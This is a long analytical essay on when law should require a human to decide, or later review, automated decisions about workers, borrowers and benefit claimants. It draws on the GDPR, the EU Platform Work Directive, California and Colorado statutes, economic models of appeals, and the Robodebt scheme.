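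Back pay or a late operation could in principle make good the harm later. But review on request puts the burden of appealing on the injured person, who is often badly placed to object. A worker removed from a platform has just lost his income, the evidence is on the platform's servers, and he may fear losing future work if he complains. The preamble to the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council on improving working* (2024), describes workers who often do not know the reasons for a decision and have no way to get an explanation, talk to a human contact or contest the result.

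Requiring a human decision first makes the company responsible for the initial check. The company has the data, chose the system and saves money by using it. If the check takes an analyst ten minutes, the company pays for that time, whereas Marek lost nine days' earnings while waiting for his appeal. A prior check would also have covered the two couriers who left for a competitor without appealing, because the analyst opens each courier's file whether or not the courier asks.

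This reasoning holds only if the analyst is good at her job. If she confirms a wrong suspension, Marek is in the same position as under the other rule, or possibly a worse one, since the platform can now tell him that a person has already reviewed the case. The EU addresses this by adding a right of review, which a union can exercise on the worker's behalf, and by protecting people who complain from retaliation. California also forbids retaliation, but an employee there who disagrees with the reviewer can use only the routes she already had, such as a union grievance or a discrimination claim.

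Supporters also want somebody to answer for the decision. The two employment laws entitle the worker to a human contact, but the contact need not be the person who decided, and neither law requires the employer to name the decision-maker. Accountability is stronger in health care. In California, a letter refusing a doctor's request must give the name and telephone number of the professional responsible. Such professionals can also lose their licences. In 1997 an Arizona appeals court held that the state medical board had authority over an insurer's medical director who had refused to approve an operation, because the refusal was a medical decision. A fraud analyst has no licence, and one who approves too many suspensions will probably answer only to a manager, who may have wanted them approved.

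### What it costs and how long it takes

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee in June 2026 that SB 947 would raise costs for employers and consumers, cover low-risk tools, expose even the smallest firms to litigation over any misstep, and discourage the development of tools that can reduce bias. The final law addresses some of these objections to the June draft. Only discipline and dismissal trigger the duty to corroborate, so employers can use scheduling software without a reviewer. Employees cannot sue under the law. An employer may keep using a tool that is less biased than its managers, provided that someone checks the result before dismissing anybody.

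The official cost estimates are for SB 7, and they are rough. Legislative staff calculated a cost of $3 million a year if ten state bodies each had to hire two more people. The Labor Commissioner expected to need about $570,000 a year for enforcement, and more if complaints exceeded a few dozen. SB 947 should cost employers less, since it doesn't require advance notices and the SB 7 estimate still included appeals. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the time managers will spend corroborating.

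Employers have a better argument about how the analyst spends that time. If 95 of every 100 couriers above the threshold really are stealing, she spends most of her day confirming suspensions that few people would have contested. Review on request would give her only the cases where someone disputes the machine's decision. The reply is that nobody knows which five are innocent until somebody has looked, and that not appealing is poor evidence of guilt, as the couriers who changed platforms show. The strength of this reply depends on how many of the innocent five would have appealed, and on whether the analyst would have recognised them as innocent.

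Insurers say that software shortens the wait for patients, and state laws mostly allow for that. California lets a program approve a request in seconds and reserves only refusals to clinicians, so nobody has to check whether approvals were wrongly granted. In June 2025, the main American insurers' associations announced that participating companies would answer at least 80 per cent of complete electronic requests in real time by 2027. The companies also affirmed that medical professionals would continue to review every request not approved on clinical grounds, and said this was already standard. After that pledge, it is difficult to argue that insurers cannot afford to have people decide refusals, although doing so costs less if each decision takes only seconds.

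Delay matters more when the person affected may be dangerous. If a passenger reports at two in the morning that a driver has assaulted her, the platform will want to lock his account immediately. Article 10(5) covers suspensions as well as closures, so even a lock for one night requires a human decision. An employee on the night desk can read the complaint, suspend the driver within a minute and leave the investigation for the morning. A small platform without a night desk would have to pay for one or let the driver keep taking passengers until the office opened.

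## Let the machine decide and guarantee a human review

A small platform with no staff on at night could handle that two o'clock complaint under the second kind of rule. Its system would lock the driver's account at once, and an employee would examine the case if the driver objected. A bank could likewise refuse loans within seconds and have staff review only the applications of people who asked for it. EU law permits this in limited circumstances. The United Kingdom now permits it for most decisions, and rules in California and Colorado that rely on later review are due to apply from 1 January 2027.

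### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 starts from the opposite position. Its first paragraph gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble to the GDPR gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Marek's suspension would qualify, because nobody looked at his file and he could no longer earn. An automated decision to show him a bicycle advertisement normally would not qualify.

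The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the paragraph prohibits serious decisions made automatically in principle, whether or not anyone invokes it. By default, then, a person must be meaningfully involved before a serious decision takes effect. The court rejected the view of some lawyers that the word "right" meant the paragraph had no effect until somebody objected. Under that view, a platform could suspend couriers automatically and involve a person only for those who complained.

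Under the three exceptions in paragraph 2, a company may leave the decision to a machine if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company cannot use the contract exception if a less intrusive method would work just as well. The authorities accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one job may have to sift them automatically. A platform can seldom rely on consent, because a courier who would lose his work by refusing has hardly agreed freely.

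Germany's tax code allows a computer to assess a tax return without any official taking part. But the return has a field for anything the taxpayer thinks needs individual attention, and an entry there sends the return to an official. A taxpayer who leaves the field empty can still object within a month of receiving the assessment.

Under paragraph 3, a company that relies on a contract or on consent must give the person at least three things: human intervention, a chance to express a point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If Marek had only the first, an employee could look at his GPS trace again and reach the same result. The second lets him send the photograph of the bag on the doormat. The third requires the platform to address his claim that the suspension was wrong. Paragraph 3 does not cover decisions that a law authorises, but that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

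Under other parts of the GDPR, the company must normally respond to a request for review within a month, though it can take two more months if the request is complex. It cannot charge for the review unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Nothing in Article 22 requires the company to suspend its decision in the meantime. A courier who waited a full month would lose about 21 working days, or €1,680 at Marek's rate.

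Article 22 makes a prior human decision the default and review on request a condition for departing from it, as Lazcoz and de Hert observed. A company must show that an exception applies before it can rely on review instead, however good its appeals process is. The article also leaves a gap when a person does take part in the decision. If an analyst examines Marek's file properly but misreads the map, the decision is no longer solely automated, so paragraph 3 gives Marek no right to a second look. He would have to rely on other law, such as the Platform Work Directive.

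### When a score is already the decision

Companies often buy scores from other companies, which makes it harder to say who decided. The 2023 ruling concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that predicts how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score. When the applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it disclosed the score and outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

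The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. If Article 22 had applied only to the lender, the agency that calculated the score would have had no duty to explain it to the person refused, and the lender would have been unable to.

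Suppose Marek's platform buys its fraud scores from an outside firm, and an analyst confirms 98 of every 100 suspensions the firm recommends. By the court's reasoning, the firm may have made the decision before she opened the file. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove this, though, because she may have examined every file and found the scores usually right. The court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes "strong", so a judge would have to ask what she looked at and whether she ever decided against a suspension despite a high score.

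The ruling makes it harder for companies to satisfy Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. A credit agency whose score effectively settles the matter needs its own exception, while a lender that wants to avoid the problem has to give other evidence real weight. In a second case, in February 2025, the court added that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. The explanation helps her decide whether she has anything to contest.

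### The proposal to loosen it

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the first two paragraphs of Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to such decisions with permission for companies to make them in the same three situations as before. This change alone might have little effect, because decisions outside those situations would remain unlawful.

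The change to the contract exception matters more. A solely automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. At present, a platform with a capable fraud team has trouble explaining why it needed to suspend couriers automatically. Under the proposal, having that team would no longer weaken its case. Many companies could then replace a prior human decision with human review on request, which the safeguards in paragraph 3 would still require.

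The Commission presented the package as a simplification. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether paragraph 1 was a ban, so the text did need clarifying, but the Commission could have done that without loosening it. In December 2026 the change was still a proposal that needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. Even if the change passed, the Platform Work Directive would continue to reserve account closures to people.

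### The Uber fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 so far is for conduct similar to that of Marek's platform. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about this. The violations took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped them.

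The case began with a complaint from 171 French drivers, which a human rights group took to the French data protection authority (CNIL) in 2020. It passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the finding to a complete absence of human intervention in the decisions. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said that drivers had suddenly lost their income and that a computer should not make such decisions on its own. In her view, then, a person should have reviewed each decision before Uber closed the account.

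Uber disputes the facts and the size of the fine. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber said its policies include human review and ways for drivers to dispute a suspension. It also said few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated for low ratings in 2021.

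Dividing the fine by those 126 drivers gives about €6.5 million each, but this exaggerates the disproportion. The count of drivers covers only one year out of several and excludes temporary suspensions for fraud, and the authority set the fine as a fraction of Uber's turnover in 2025.

The dispute over permanent deactivations is mostly about evidence. Uber has to show that staff reviewed each one and that their review was meaningful. In an earlier case that drivers brought against Uber, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that human involvement in several deactivations was little more than symbolic. Uber's point that temporary suspensions are brief could matter, because Article 22 applies only to decisions with significant effects. It may not cover a twenty-minute suspension, but a driver suspended for a weekend can lose his best-paid hours.

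The opportunity to dispute a suspension is a weaker defence. Article 22 requires such an opportunity when a company relies on the contract or consent exception, but having an appeals process does not qualify a company for either exception. Uber has appealed against the fine, and no court has given a final judgment. The drivers receive none of the fine, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

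### The United Kingdom and California

In Britain, the same fraud suspensions might now be lawful. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A company no longer has to fit one of three exceptions to automate a significant decision. Instead, it must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tight restrictions remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity.

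If Marek worked in Manchester, the platform could lock his account based on his GPS trace and wait for him to object. If it locked his account after a failed face scan, the stricter rule would probably apply, because data that identifies someone by their face is sensitive too. The act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and it lets ministers specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count. A future government could therefore narrow or widen the right to review without passing a new act.

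California's new privacy regulations let a business that uses a machine for a significant decision choose whether to offer an opt-out or a human appeal, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*. If the business offers an opt-out, a customer can refuse the machine in advance and have her case decided by another process. With an appeal, the machine decides first, and she can then take the result to a person with authority to overturn it.

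Many businesses will probably prefer offering an appeal to offering an opt-out, because it is cheaper. Anyone may opt out, including the large majority whom the machine would have approved, while only people with a bad result have a reason to appeal. But if a business offers only an appeal, a customer who distrusts the machine cannot avoid it. For some hiring and admissions decisions, a business does not have to offer either, provided that its system only assesses a candidate's ability to perform, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

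The regulations apply only where a system substantially replaces human decision-making. A business is exempt if its reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Companies with annual revenue below roughly $28 million are also exempt, unless they handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal data.

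Unlike California's new employment law, the regulations cover independent contractors as well as employees, so they may protect a courier in Marek's position there.

### Colorado's two acts

Colorado was the first American state to pass a broad law on AI in important decisions. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, would have let people appeal an adverse decision, with human review "if technically feasible". A business could have withheld the appeal if it was not in the person's interest, for instance because delay might endanger their life. Legislators postponed the act and then repealed it before it took effect. They passed the replacement, SB 26-189, within two weeks of its introduction, by 34 votes to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The governor signed it on 14 May 2026.

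The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as signed, describes the review in much more detail. The 2024 clause did not say what a human reviewer had to do, so a glance at the screen by a clerk might have met the requirement. "Meaningful human review" now requires a reviewer designated by the business who is trained for the task and can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider available, relevant primary evidence and must not default to the system's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the system's purpose, where it is unreliable, what kinds of data it uses and which factors mainly produced the result.

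This is one of the fullest legal definitions of a genuine review, but it does not mention time. A reviewer with authority, training and a complete file may still have only three minutes to read it. The act also does not require the reviewer to be a different person from the one who made the original decision. It is hard to prove or disprove in a single case that a reviewer "does not default to the system output". This is easier to test across many cases, because a reviewer who has upheld the system 500 times out of 500 would need to explain why. For at least three years, businesses must keep records that demonstrate compliance, which an investigator may be able to use for such a test.

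The guarantee of a review is weaker than before. A business must offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The earlier limit, technical feasibility, would have excused few businesses, since a person can nearly always read a file. Commercial reasonableness depends on cost, which is highest for the businesses that refuse the most people by machine. An employer that rejected 40,000 applicants could argue that it cannot afford to reconsider everyone who asks, even though a faulty model would have wrongly rejected more people there than at a small firm.

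A model might rank an applicant for a warehouse job 412th, too low for any recruiter to see her application. The employer has thirty days after the decision to tell her in plain language what part the system played and how to ask for a review. She may correct an error in her data, such as a missing forklift licence, but she cannot demand a correction of the score. The act sets no deadline for the review and does not require the employer to keep the vacancy open meanwhile.

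Many others have no such right. The act covers jobs only where they create, or may create, an employer-employee relationship, so it would not normally help a self-employed courier. It also excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology, although the wording leaves some doubt whether this means all such technology or only controls that other laws require. Insurers covered by Colorado's separate rules on algorithms count as compliant, and most of the act does not apply to health-care bodies covered by federal privacy law, except as employers.

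Only the attorney general can enforce the right. An applicant whose request goes unanswered cannot sue under the act, though she keeps any claim she has under other laws, such as those against discrimination. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a business 60 days to fix a violation before going to court, if the violation can be fixed and was neither knowing nor repeated. Legislators assumed the work would require 0.4 of a full-time post and set aside $46,190 for the first year.

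Much now depends on the attorney general's rules, which the act requires by 1 January 2027. In *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), the Colorado Department of Law promised to clarify when a review is meaningful and when it is commercially reasonable. The department published a draft in August and a revision on 6 October, then held a hearing on 26 October. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's x.AI could still delay the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

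Much of the argument has been about when the right arises. The system's output must "materially influence" the decision, meaning that it was more than a minor factor and affected the outcome. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set out two possible tests. The stricter one counts an output unless its effect was trivial, while the looser one may exclude it if other information played a significantly larger role. Both presume influence if the decision-maker saw the output and the decision agreed with it, but the business can rebut that presumption.

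The department chose the looser test in October. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the choice but objected to letting agreement between the output and the decision trigger the presumption. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued that this trigger confuses correlation with causation, because a reviewer who independently agrees with an accurate tool looks the same as one who copied it. The analyst who confirms 98 in every 100 suspensions presents the same difficulty. The presumption handles it sensibly by requiring the business to produce evidence of independent thought, which only the business has. A business that doesn't produce it must send a notice and consider offering a review, which is a modest burden.

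The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC, a privacy group, argued at the hearing that many of the draft rules would let businesses keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

### The right to contest

None of these laws makes the machine's decision final, and their supporters can defend them on grounds beyond convenience. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban made the fullest legal case in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). American proposals at the time concentrated on testing and governing systems before their use, but Kaminski and Urban argued that individuals also need a right to challenge the result. They drew on due process, which lets someone who is about to lose something important learn the reasons and answer them.

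A prior human decision does not necessarily provide this. The analyst on the fraud desk has only the information the model had, while Marek has the photograph. Unless the rule also requires her to hear from him, she decides without the best evidence in the case. An appeal brings in that evidence and gives the reviewer a specific claim to test instead of a general instruction to look for errors.

Kaminski and Urban classify rights to contest by whether they are precise rules or broad standards, and by whether they only provide a procedure or also define what counts as a wrong decision. Article 22 is a broad standard that only provides a procedure. It lets a person contest a decision without specifying the grounds on which they should win. The American law on credit card disputes is much more precise. It lists the billing errors a customer can dispute and gives them 60 days to write in. The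 card company then has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute, and the customer may withhold the disputed amount in the meantime.

That last provision gives the dispute suspensive effect, so the company bears the delay. The customer starts in a good position because she still has the money and the company must collect it. But Marek's platform already holds his €212, so a law that copied the credit card model would have to make the platform release the money or reopen the account while he waited for an answer.

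### Shavell's model of appeals

The economist and lawyer Steven Shavell made a different argument in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). People who lose a case often know whether the decision was wrong. If those with a good complaint appeal and the others do not, the courts learn where their errors are without searching for them. The same reasoning applies to any large organisation that makes mistakes.

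Suppose that a person who wins an appeal gains an amount *g*, and that appealing costs him *c* in time, money and trouble. The reviewer overturns a wrong decision with probability *q* and a correct one with probability *r*, where *q* is larger than *r*. Someone whom the machine has wronged can expect to gain *q* × *g*, so he appeals if that is more than *c*. Someone whom the machine treated correctly can expect only *r* × *g*, so he stays away if that is less than *c*. Both conditions hold when

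*r* × *g* < *c* < *q* × *g*.

Suppose getting an account back is worth €500, and the reviewer overturns 80 per cent of wrong suspensions and 10 per cent of correct ones. An appeal is then worth €400 on average to an innocent courier and €50 to a thief. If appealing costs an amount between the two, such as €100, every innocent courier appeals and no thief does.

Reviewing only appeals can save a lot of time. In the example of the 100 flagged couriers, 95 of whom really are stealing, an analyst who spends ten minutes on each file before any suspension needs 1,000 minutes. If she is as accurate as the reviewer, she clears four of the five innocent couriers on average. A reviewer who sees only those five couriers' appeals clears the same number in 50 minutes. The platform could instead spend the original 1,000 minutes on the five appeals, giving each more than three hours, enough to telephone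 the customer and look at the building. However, the innocent couriers still lose their earnings while they wait, and that loss has to be weighed against the time saved.

Shavell noted that the state can adjust the cost of an appeal. If appeals are so cheap that everyone brings one, a fee will discourage people with a bad case, and if they are too expensive, a subsidy will help people with a good one. A courier may value the effort of filling in an online form at only €10, well below the €50 at which thieves give up. All 100 would then appeal, and the platform would have at least as much reading to do as if a person had decided each case beforehand.

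A deposit that only unsuccessful appellants forfeit would solve this in theory. With the same figures, any deposit above about €45 would deter the thieves, while the innocent would still appeal even if it were far higher. But Marek has just lost his income and might not have €45 to spare. The GDPR also generally forbids such a charge, so companies subject to Article 22 have to accept some hopeless appeals. That is probably better than excluding people who can't afford a deposit.

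Shavell's condition also fails when people do not know that they were wronged. Marek knows where he stood, but the applicant in 412th place has no idea how a fair reading would have ranked her. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the model was wrong about her, her expected gain from appealing, on the same figures, is (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) × €500, or €67.50. She will not spend €100 on an appeal, even if the model did misjudge her. Applicants who know as little as she does will all make the same choice, so the employer learns nothing from it about where its errors are. This is the best argument for notices that give actual reasons.

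The reviewer also has to be better than the machine. If she sees only the GPS trace, she can't tell Marek from a thief and is as likely to uphold his suspension as the thief's. As *q* falls towards *r*, the range of workable costs shrinks, and it disappears when the two are equal. Colorado requires primary evidence and training, which helps keep *q* above *r*, but letting a business refuse reviews as commercially unreasonable lowers the chance of success for everyone with a good case.

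The condition also assumes that everyone has the same amount to gain. A thief who makes €5,000 from a stolen account expects €500 from an appeal even at a 10 per cent chance, while an honest courier with €500 at stake expects €400. Any cost high enough to deter the thief would therefore also deter the honest courier. The two couriers who left for a competitor had little to gain from reopening their old accounts. If reopening them was worth €10, the couriers were right not to fill in even a simple form.

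## Oversee the system rather than the single case

Marek's successful appeal did not help the two couriers who left for a competitor, because it did not change the rule that had flagged all three at the tower blocks.

Supporters of the third position think the errors that matter most come from a rule or model that an organisation applies to everyone. A person who reads one file at a time is badly placed to notice these errors. On this view, somebody should test the system before anyone uses it, monitor its results afterwards, and have the power to change it or switch it off.

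### Oversight that nobody has tested

Ben Green of the University of Michigan made the fullest case against relying on a human check in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 does. Fourteen, including manuals for software that scores criminal defendants, stressed that officials may depart from the machine's advice. The other seven called for "meaningful" oversight. Policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can do this kind of checking, and Green concluded from the research that people mostly cannot do it reliably.

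Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff. They then ask the same staff to pick out its bad predictions, which Green considers harder than making a prediction from scratch. Bad predictions are easier to spot when the person has evidence that the algorithm lacks, such as Marek's photograph of the bag on the doormat.

Green also argues that a useless check does harm, because it makes a bad system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked how accurate it was.

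The human check can also shift the blame. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The case doesn't prove that oversight must fail, since detectives could perhaps use even such a poor tool for leads if they investigated each one properly, but the chief and the companies had given them the tool.

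Green would require the agency to publish a written justification for the algorithm before using it, and would rule out some uses however accurate the software became. For other uses, the agency would consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. A reliable algorithm could largely decide alone where little judgement is needed, and an unreliable one should have no part in decisions that need a lot. In mixed cases, people would decide by default, and the agency could bring in the algorithm only if trials showed that it improved their decisions.

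Those trials would test the people and the software together, first with volunteers in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. A public body would have to approve the result. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments have needed the council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. After adoption, the agency would keep tracking how often staff override the algorithm, and in whose cases.

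The proposal is for governments, but Marek's platform could run the same trial. It could give its analysts 500 old files, including 25 in which it knows the courier was innocent, and count how many of the 25 they clear. If they cleared only five, the platform could hardly present their approval as a safeguard.

### A right to a good machine

Huq rejects a general right to a human decision, but he doesn't want machines to make decisions that depend on moral judgement or those where there is nothing measurable to predict. For other decisions, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, which people could enforce in court. At a minimum, the tool must not be trained on flawed data and must meet common industry standards for performance. Huq concedes that the legal standards for due process, privacy and equality still need working out.

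In statistics, calibration has a narrower meaning. A fraud score is calibrated if, among couriers who score 0.93, about 93 in every 100 are stealing. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, about seven in every 100 of those couriers would lose their accounts despite being innocent. Huq accepts such errors. Criminal courts also tolerate some wrongful convictions, because they require proof beyond reasonable doubt rather than certainty. For Huq, the important question is whether the system that classified the person is flawed, and a single mistake does not settle that.

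Huq doubts a central assumption of Shavell's model of appeals, that people with a good complaint come forward and the others stay away. He expects money, education and social class to determine who appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. If the reviewers give way, the appeals add errors. He also argues that if a fact matters and the model lacks it, the agency should add it for everybody, since correcting cases one by one can delay fixing the model.

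That works for the tower blocks, which an engineer can mark on a map. It works less well for facts that arise once, such as a bag on a particular doormat. Huq's opening example is also a problem for his argument. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who had applied for federal housing assistance. Improving the software the following year would not have housed her, and the mistake came to light only because one conscientious official looked into it.

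### What the person is there for

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise lawmakers who notice something machines do badly, add a person who is supposed to do it well, and assume the combination will have the strengths of both. Adding the person changes the work, often for the worse, and lawmakers seldom say what the person is for. The paper takes no side on whether people or machines should decide.

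They list nine possible purposes for having a person in the system. A person may correct errors, take over when the system breaks down, give reasons, show respect for the individual, or bear responsibility. A person may also slow the process, preserve a job, help others use the system, or prove that somebody did something about the risk. These purposes call for different powers. An analyst who is supposed to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is supposed to explain the result must understand it but needn't be able to change it, and one who is there to take the blame only has to be present.

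Crootof and colleagues point to American railway regulation as a better model. Designers of systems that stop trains automatically must allow for how much information a driver can absorb. Companies must keep a log of hazards and write down their assumptions about human performance, so that someone can check them later. A platform under such a rule might record its assumption that analysts will spend ten minutes on each file and clear four of every five innocent couriers. A year later, an inspector could compare those figures with what happened. Such regulation is expensive, as Crootof and colleagues acknowledge, and it exists mainly where failures can kill people.

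Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many no longer checked, and began seizing wages and tax refunds from those who didn't answer. An audit found that 93 per cent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure the reviewers' exact effect. They probably prevented many false accusations, but a process that gets 44 per cent of its accusations wrong is still indefensible.

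### Robodebt

The best-known failure of this kind is the Australian scheme later known as Robodebt. Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, because their benefit for each fortnight depends on what they earned in it. The tax office, however, gave the welfare department annual figures. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains that a computer divided a person's pay for the year by 26 and compared the average with each fortnightly report. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had hidden income and asked them to prove otherwise. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment.

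Suppose a student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then stops work and claims a benefit for the other sixteen fortnights of the year. She truthfully reports no income while on the benefit. Her annual pay of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight, so the computer records A$500 of undeclared income for each of the sixteen fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the computer calculates a debt of A$175 for each of them, or A$2,800 in all, although she owes nothing.

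Averaging is reliable only for people whose pay hardly varies, and many people on benefits have irregular work. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the later inquiry, notes on Austaxpolicy that students are especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Before the scheme, staff who found a mismatch would normally seek payslips or ask the employer. Under Robodebt, recipients had to do that work themselves, and some had to find evidence of what they had earned in 2010.

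Officials had several chances to stop it. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with social security law, but the proposal a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. In early 2017, after public criticism, the Ombudsman investigated and concluded that the system complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in March 2026 that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the 2015 proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. It did not refer the two officials for prosecution, because criminal courts could not admit key parts of the evidence.

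This history is a problem for the third position. Australia had both an approval before launch and an independent inquiry into the whole system. Both failed because they depended on what officials chose to disclose. Green's procedure would have done better only if it had forced the department to publish the formula. Anyone who had worked irregular hours could then have seen the formula's flaw.

Individual review repeatedly found the error. In 2016 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard appeals against government decisions, began to rule against averaging. On 8 March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, gave the first of five decisions explaining why the debts were unlawful. According to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the minister Bill Shorten told parliament that the tribunal had ruled against averaging in at least 424 cases.

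The people who won these cases no longer had to pay, but the department went on using the formula for everyone else. An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, but the department didn't appeal. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the later inquiry's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) describes how the department dropped Madeleine Masterton's debt when she took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, and so avoided a ruling. The department had already received advice that the scheme was probably unlawful.

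The department's own reviewers were less useful than the tribunal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews in 2017, agreed at the inquiry that averaging could produce inaccurate figures. But according to The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023), some in the department thought they could rely on the tax data when they could not reach an employer. A reviewer who averages the same annual figure over 26 fortnights will get the same false debt.

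In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that aspects of averaging broke the law. In November the government stopped raising debts on averages alone, and the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared invalid the debt of another claimant, Deanna Amato. Her case helped to end the scheme after 424 others had failed to. It was in open court, and the government could not treat the court's declaration as one tribunal member's opinion.

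When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, raised against some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this and promised to refund it, and the settlement added A$112 million. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. SBS reported that Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry, had advised against a compensation scheme because it would be too complex, and had preferred that welfare payments be raised for everyone. Higher payments would help many people on low incomes, but they would do little for a former student who had repaid a false debt and no longer claimed benefits.

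### What an audit cannot give one person

That former student is the main reason supporters of both other positions object to relying on system oversight. An auditor measures how a system performs across many people, and a good average can conceal a group for whom it works badly. Suppose 1,000 couriers have scores of about 0.93 and 70 of them are innocent, as the score predicts. Fifty of the 1,000 deliver to tower blocks, and 40 of those are innocent. The score passes the calibration test, yet it is wrong about four in every five couriers at the towers. An auditor could discover this by sorting the results by address, but might have no reason to do so without a complaint like Marek's.

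Even a perfect audit would not reopen Marek's account or repay his losses. Supporters of review on request can point out that the tribunal gave hundreds of Australians the right result while the officials responsible for the system defended it.

In further support of having a person decide first, Solove and Matsumi (2024) contend that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh, and that relying on what can be counted changes the decision itself. They concede that people often review algorithms badly, so their argument better supports having a person make the decision than having one approve a score. A contributor to the legal site Jotwell adds that a bureaucracy owes people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what losing a benefit means. Neither an audit nor a hurried analyst who never speaks to Marek can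 meet that obligation.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) did not choose between these positions. It recommended a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and publication of the rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. It also asked the government to consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and wanted the welfare agency to stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, which would give the dispute suspensive effect. Automated collection can defeat such a rule. The law blog barnoldlaw (2022) reproduces evidence to a Senate inquiry about a woman with a brain injury who kept getting calls demanding repayment during her review. Staff said that the computer was making the calls and that they couldn't override it.

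### What auditors need from the files

An auditor can find a faulty rule only if the organisation keeps the right records of single cases. For Marek's platform, these would include the data behind each score, the version of the rule that applied, what the analyst looked at, and why she departed from the score, if she did. The record of an appeal should give the reason for the result, such as "GPS error near tower blocks", rather than just "Account restored", so that an engineer who sees the same reason three times knows where to look.

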